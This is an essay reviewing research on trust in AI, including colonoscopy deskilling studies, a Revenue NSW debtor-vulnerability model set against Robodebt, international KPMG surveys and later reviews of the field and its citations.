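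Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials generally find that AI raises detection, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it on some days made doctors worse on days without it.

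A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
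|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, in one case only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change in their skills. The trial also ran for more than three years, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

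The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors relied on the AI too little to lose any skill, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

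For now, deskilling looks like a plausible risk that deserves better trials, not an established effect of using AI. Sánchez similarly treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study that was open to other explanations. Neither colonoscopy study measured how much the doctors trusted the AI, so neither tested whether too much trust erodes their skills.

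## What research did the authors call for, and how has the paper been used since?

Lockey and colleagues call for research that studies several stakeholder groups of the same AI system together. Most earlier work had studied a single group, usually end users or domain experts. They suggest this is because many of the studies were experiments, which tend to treat participants as stand-in users or give them no clear role.

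Lockey and colleagues give two reasons for studying stakeholder groups together. Groups that face different risks judge a system by different signs, and firms that innovate with AI find it easier to win trust when their stakeholders are aligned. If a hospital adds explanations to a diagnostic system, patients may find them reassuring, while doctors, who have to defend the diagnosis, may find them too vague to use. Researchers who studied only patients would conclude that explanations build trust and would miss the doctors' objection.

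Lockey and colleagues also want researchers to treat society as a stakeholder, which few had done. This is the vaguest part of their agenda, because they don't say whether researchers should survey the public, interview regulators or measure what happens when a whole country uses a system. These methods could give quite different answers.

The authors recommend field experiments and longitudinal case studies, which follow a system over months or years. People probably behave differently in a self-driving car on a road than in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them. Case studies could also show whether the expectations of different groups converge or diverge over time. But they provide weaker evidence about causes, since a researcher following a real hospital can't change one thing and keep everything else the same. Field experiments give researchers more control, but they need an organisation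 that is willing to give some of its staff or customers a different system.

The last part of the agenda is about calibrated trust. Most studies test whether a feature such as accuracy or a human-like voice raises trust. But explanations and human-like design can raise trust even in a bad system, and Lockey and colleagues point out that encouraging people to trust without good reasons can be manipulative. They call for research on what leads people to trust a system as much as it deserves, and on how to design AI so that mistakes do less harm. To study calibrated trust, researchers have to measure both how well the system works and how much people trust it. For example, a doctor with calibrated trust would rely on a system more for the kind of scan it reads much better.

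### A case study of debt collection

The authors came closest to carrying out this agenda in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, a study of an Australian tax and fines agency. Smith, Gillespie, Lockey and three colleagues published it in the *Information Systems Journal* in March 2026. It is one of eight case studies in a larger project on trust in government AI, and the eight together include more than 100 interviews.

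The agency, Revenue NSW, collects money owed to the state of New South Wales. It can recover overdue debts by taking money straight from a debtor's bank account, which is called garnisheeing. After the agency automated this process, transactions rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% of the orders succeeded, and the software did not account for whether debtors could afford to lose the money. Complaints increased, and the state Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, found that garnisheeing with no human judgement was unlawful.

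In 2018 Revenue NSW introduced a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable debtors. The model compares each debtor with people the agency already knows to be vulnerable, using more than 20 attributes such as age, address, amount owed and any known time in prison. Similar debtors come off the list for automatic garnisheeing. A case worker then contacts them and decides whether to offer an alternative to payment, such as an education or drug rehabilitation programme.

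Smith and colleagues interviewed 14 people between October 2021 and October 2022, for an average of 57 minutes. Seven worked at Revenue NSW, as developers, managers and project sponsors. The other seven worked elsewhere in government and included privacy and information regulators, specialists in AI and law, and the politician accountable for the system. The researchers also read media reports, parliamentary transcripts and the Ombudsman's reports, and checked their findings at a meeting in September 2025.

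They identified six approaches that helped the agency to show it was using AI in a trustworthy way:

| Approach | What Revenue NSW did |
|---|---|
| A benevolent purpose | Used the model to protect vulnerable debtors, alongside other help such as a protected minimum bank balance |
| Radical honesty | Told the Ombudsman, legal aid lawyers and union delegates about problems, and asked what it had overlooked |
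| Diverse expertise | Had data scientists sit with case workers and listen to calls from debtors |
| Rigorous testing and monitoring | Chose traceable decision trees over neural networks; kept the live model fixed until a retrained one proved more accurate and was still explainable enough |
| Human discretion | Let staff overrule the model |
| Support from law and governance | Took legal advice, arranged independent audits and asked for a legal change to remove its power to imprison people for unpaid fines |

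Some of the findings are the kind that Lockey et al. (2021) hoped case studies would produce. For example, some staff welcomed the model because it would reduce repetitive work, while others feared for their jobs, and one manager held fortnightly sessions to answer their questions. A senior manager also recalled that honesty about the system's problems lowered trust at first and raised it later. Researchers who ran only one survey, early in the project, might have concluded that openness harms trust.

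The study is only partly longitudinal. The documents date from different stages of the project, but the interviews began about three years after the model was introduced and rely on people's memories. Interviewees who knew that the project had won an award may have remembered its early decisions as wiser than they seemed at the time. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the risk of faulty memory and hindsight.

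The mix of stakeholders is also narrower than it first appears. Smith and colleagues list only one interviewee as a domain expert, and that person was a manager. They interviewed no debtors because privacy rules prevented them from identifying those affected, so their evidence about debtors comes from officials, the media and the number of complaints.

Complaints about garnisheeing that required action fell by 87%, from 214 in 2015–16 to 28 in 2019–20, and the Ombudsman credited the model. However, the agency had also introduced the protected minimum balance in 2016 and human oversight of garnisheeing in 2019, and either could have prevented complaints. Smith and colleagues treat the fall as an indicator of citizens' trust, but people may have had less to complain about. A debtor whose bank account the agency leaves alone may not know the model exists, in which case they can't be said to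 trust it.

### The contrast with Robodebt

Smith and colleagues compare the Revenue NSW model with Robodebt, an automated system that the federal welfare agency Centrelink introduced in 2016. Robodebt sent welfare recipients debt notices, some of them wrong, and left people to prove they didn't owe the money. The government kept it running for three years despite plenty of evidence of errors, and it turned out to be unlawful.

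The two systems are reasonable to compare because Australian government agencies used both to help collect money from individuals, and both agencies faced legal challenges. Smith and colleagues find that the systems differed in purpose, openness, design and respect for the law. Revenue NSW consulted regulators and let staff overrule its model. Centrelink failed to consult key organisations, ignored criticism, and told staff to accept the system's calculations and discourage people from contesting them.

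The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most. Robodebt demanded money from people, whereas the Revenue NSW model stopped the agency from taking it, so the Revenue NSW model would probably have been more popular however the agency had gone about it. One of the agency's own developers said that winning support was "incredibly easy" because the aim was to reduce harm, and that a model for targeting garnishee orders would have been "a completely different story". This suggests that much of the support came from the model's purpose. The other five approaches may well have helped, but a better test of them would be an agency that used them for something people disliked.

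Smith and colleagues also chose the case because people had accepted the system and central government had called it an exemplar. They report seeing the same approaches in several other public projects. To find out whether the approaches build trust, they would also need to look for projects that used them and failed to gain it.

The case contains less about calibrated trust. Smith and colleagues deliberately focus on how an agency can show that it deserves trust, because that is what its leaders control. They report that the model was 96% accurate in a 2018 test on 250,000 customers. The test compared the model's decisions with those that Revenue NSW staff would have made, so it would not detect a kind of hardship that staff also tend to miss.

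Smith and colleagues also write that neither type of error would disadvantage customers. This is true of people the model wrongly labels vulnerable, since they keep their money. But a vulnerable person it misses could lose money unless a member of staff catches the mistake. A study of calibrated trust would need to compare how often such mistakes happen with how much case workers, regulators or debtors trust the system, which Smith and colleagues don't do.

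### The authors' surveys and other follow-up work

Steve Lockey's University of Queensland staff profile lists several other follow-ups. One is a 2023 conference paper by Pool, Smith and colleagues on the benefits and vulnerabilities of stakeholders in an AI-enabled community safety service. It applies the question behind the 2021 concept matrix to a single service and also covers what each group might gain.

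Lockey and Gillespie wrote a new research agenda for trust in AI as a chapter in Mayer and Mayer's *A Research Agenda for Trust* (2024). That year, they and two colleagues presented a "critical systematic review" of the subject at the Academy of Management's annual meeting. In 2025 they published a chapter on what supports trust in AI in 17 countries.

The team's largest follow-up is a series of surveys with KPMG, which covered five countries in 2021, 17 in 2023 and 47 in 2025. Smith and colleagues cite the last two as evidence that their six approaches would work elsewhere. In the 17-country survey, 95% of people said the principles and practices of trustworthy AI were important for their trust. In the 47-country survey of about 48,000 people, a large majority said safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, human override and regulation would make them more willing to trust AI systems. People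 in richer countries were generally less trusting and more likely to think current safeguards were inadequate.

These surveys partly answer the call to treat society as a stakeholder, because they show what the public expects. But the public may not have noticed some of the risks to society in the matrix. If a biased hiring system shuts out the same applicants across an industry, a survey of attitudes is unlikely to reveal it.

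Surveys of this kind can't address other parts of the agenda. They don't bring together the doctors, patients and regulators involved with one system, and they record what people say rather than what they do when something is at stake. Repeating a survey shows how national averages change, but not how any individual's trust develops unless the same people answer each time. Surveys about AI in general also can't measure calibration, because researchers have no particular system whose performance they could compare with people's trust.

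In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that asking whether people trust AI means little without specifying which AI and for what task. Their evidence includes the 47-country survey, in which almost half of people were willing to trust AI overall, but trust was higher for AI in healthcare than for generative AI or AI used in human resources.

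### What later reviews found missing

Other researchers shared the 2021 review's call for long-term studies. *Twenty-four years of empirical research on trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Glikson and Woolley had already asked for research on long-term interactions between people and AI. Vereschak and colleagues, who reviewed 83 articles in 2021, recommended studying trust during long-term, real-world use and distinguishing it from reliance. Lockey and colleagues' proposal to study several groups around the same system is more distinctive.

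Benk and colleagues searched five databases using terms that included "robot", "expert system" and "autonomous vehicle", which the 2021 search had left out. Two people independently screened the results and kept 1,156 empirical articles, compared with 58 in the 2021 review. The difference is partly due to timing, because the later search ran to the end of 2023 and the field was growing quickly. The phrase "trust in AI" returned 1,140 results on Google Scholar for 2018 to 2020 and 7,310 for the next three years.

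They found that Western countries and technical fields dominate the research, that researchers move on to new applications before they have understood trust in any one of them, and that most studies are still exploratory. The finding that researchers move on too early fits well with the 2021 call for detailed case studies. Lockey and colleagues had missed the geographic imbalance. Their agenda lists groups of stakeholders but not where they live, so a study of doctors, patients and regulators in Brisbane would satisfy it without addressing that imbalance. The later KPMG surveys cover many more countries, but they only measure attitudes.

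Banczyk and Dibbern (2026), in *The Architecture of AI-Trust*, reviewed 57 studies for the same Hawaii conference five years after Lockey and colleagues. They criticize earlier research for studying individual influences on trust without bringing them together. Their framework divides these influences into those that depend on the user, those that depend on the context, and "dynamic" ones. It also lists emotion among five bases of trust, whereas the 2021 review excluded studies that equated trust with emotion.

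Banczyk and Dibbern also distinguish three ways of thinking about trust in AI, which treat the AI as something like a person, as a technology or as a product of its provider. This would be useful in a study of several groups, because people in each group could say they trusted the system and mean different things. At Revenue NSW, a case worker might trust the model because its predictions were usually right, while a regulator might trust the agency that ran it.

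Everett and colleagues address a problem with many of the studies in the 2021 review. They separate trustworthiness (whether a system deserves trust, or whether people think it does), trust (a willingness to rely on it) and trusting behaviour (such as acting on its advice). These do not always match. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. The people who obeyed a faulty robot they rated as untrustworthy showed a similar gap between stated trust and behaviour. Everett and colleagues therefore warn policymakers not to treat use of AI as evidence of public trust, and the same caution applies to the fall in complaints at Revenue NSW.

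They also repeat two of the 2021 review's requests. Much of the research they cite measured people only once, so they ask for longitudinal studies, partly because AI changes so fast that older findings may no longer apply. They also want people's trust in a system to match how trustworthy it is. But they go further by asking whether even this calibrated trust is always a good aim. For example, even if an AI system graded students' work as well as a teacher does, parents might still have good reasons to want a teacher.

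Everett and colleagues cite nearly 200 works, including the 2025 KPMG survey but not the 2021 review. The three earlier reviews of the field that Benk and colleagues describe don't include it either. Later researchers seem to have made similar calls for research without relying on the paper. This is some evidence that Lockey and colleagues identified real gaps, but that their paper had little influence on the field's direction.

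### How other researchers cite the paper

There is no reliable citation count for the 2021 paper alone. The closest figure is the 234 citations for all of Lockey's papers combined, shown in August 2025 by Rankless' *Steven Lockey*, a profile based on the open research index OpenAlex. The review alone could have more than 234 citations in OpenAlex, because Rankless counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited.

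Other indexes could give quite different numbers. Google Scholar searches the web widely and includes theses, preprints and reports, while Scopus covers a selected list of journals, books and conference proceedings. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar combine records from many sources and can miss a citation if they fail to match it to the right paper. Rankless applies a stricter rule, which excludes recent papers most often because they have had little time to be cited. It lists 13 papers by Lockey, while his university profile lists 31 works, including reports and newspaper articles.

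Smith and colleagues cite the paper for the general point that digital technologies make people vulnerable, and do not present their case study as a response to its research agenda. Blincoe, Luczak-Roesch and colleagues use its list of five trust challenges in *Human-centric Literature on Trust for SfTI Veracity Spearhead* (2023), a review for a New Zealand research programme.

Blincoe and colleagues' one-sentence summary omits much of the 2021 review and makes it sound like a list of worries about AI. They describe the automation challenge as "automation resulting in job loss", although Lockey and colleagues also discuss over-reliance, loss of skill and whether a human should have the final say. On anthropomorphism, they mention only the danger that people will overestimate an AI system, not the finding that human-like features generally increase trust. They also leave out the matrix and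 the research agenda.

Government documents have also cited Lockey's research. The University of Queensland names the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 report on technology and the Australian government's 2021 AI Action Plan, but doesn't say which of his works they used. The 2020 survey of Australians is a more likely source than the review, because the survey gave policymakers figures on Australian public opinion.
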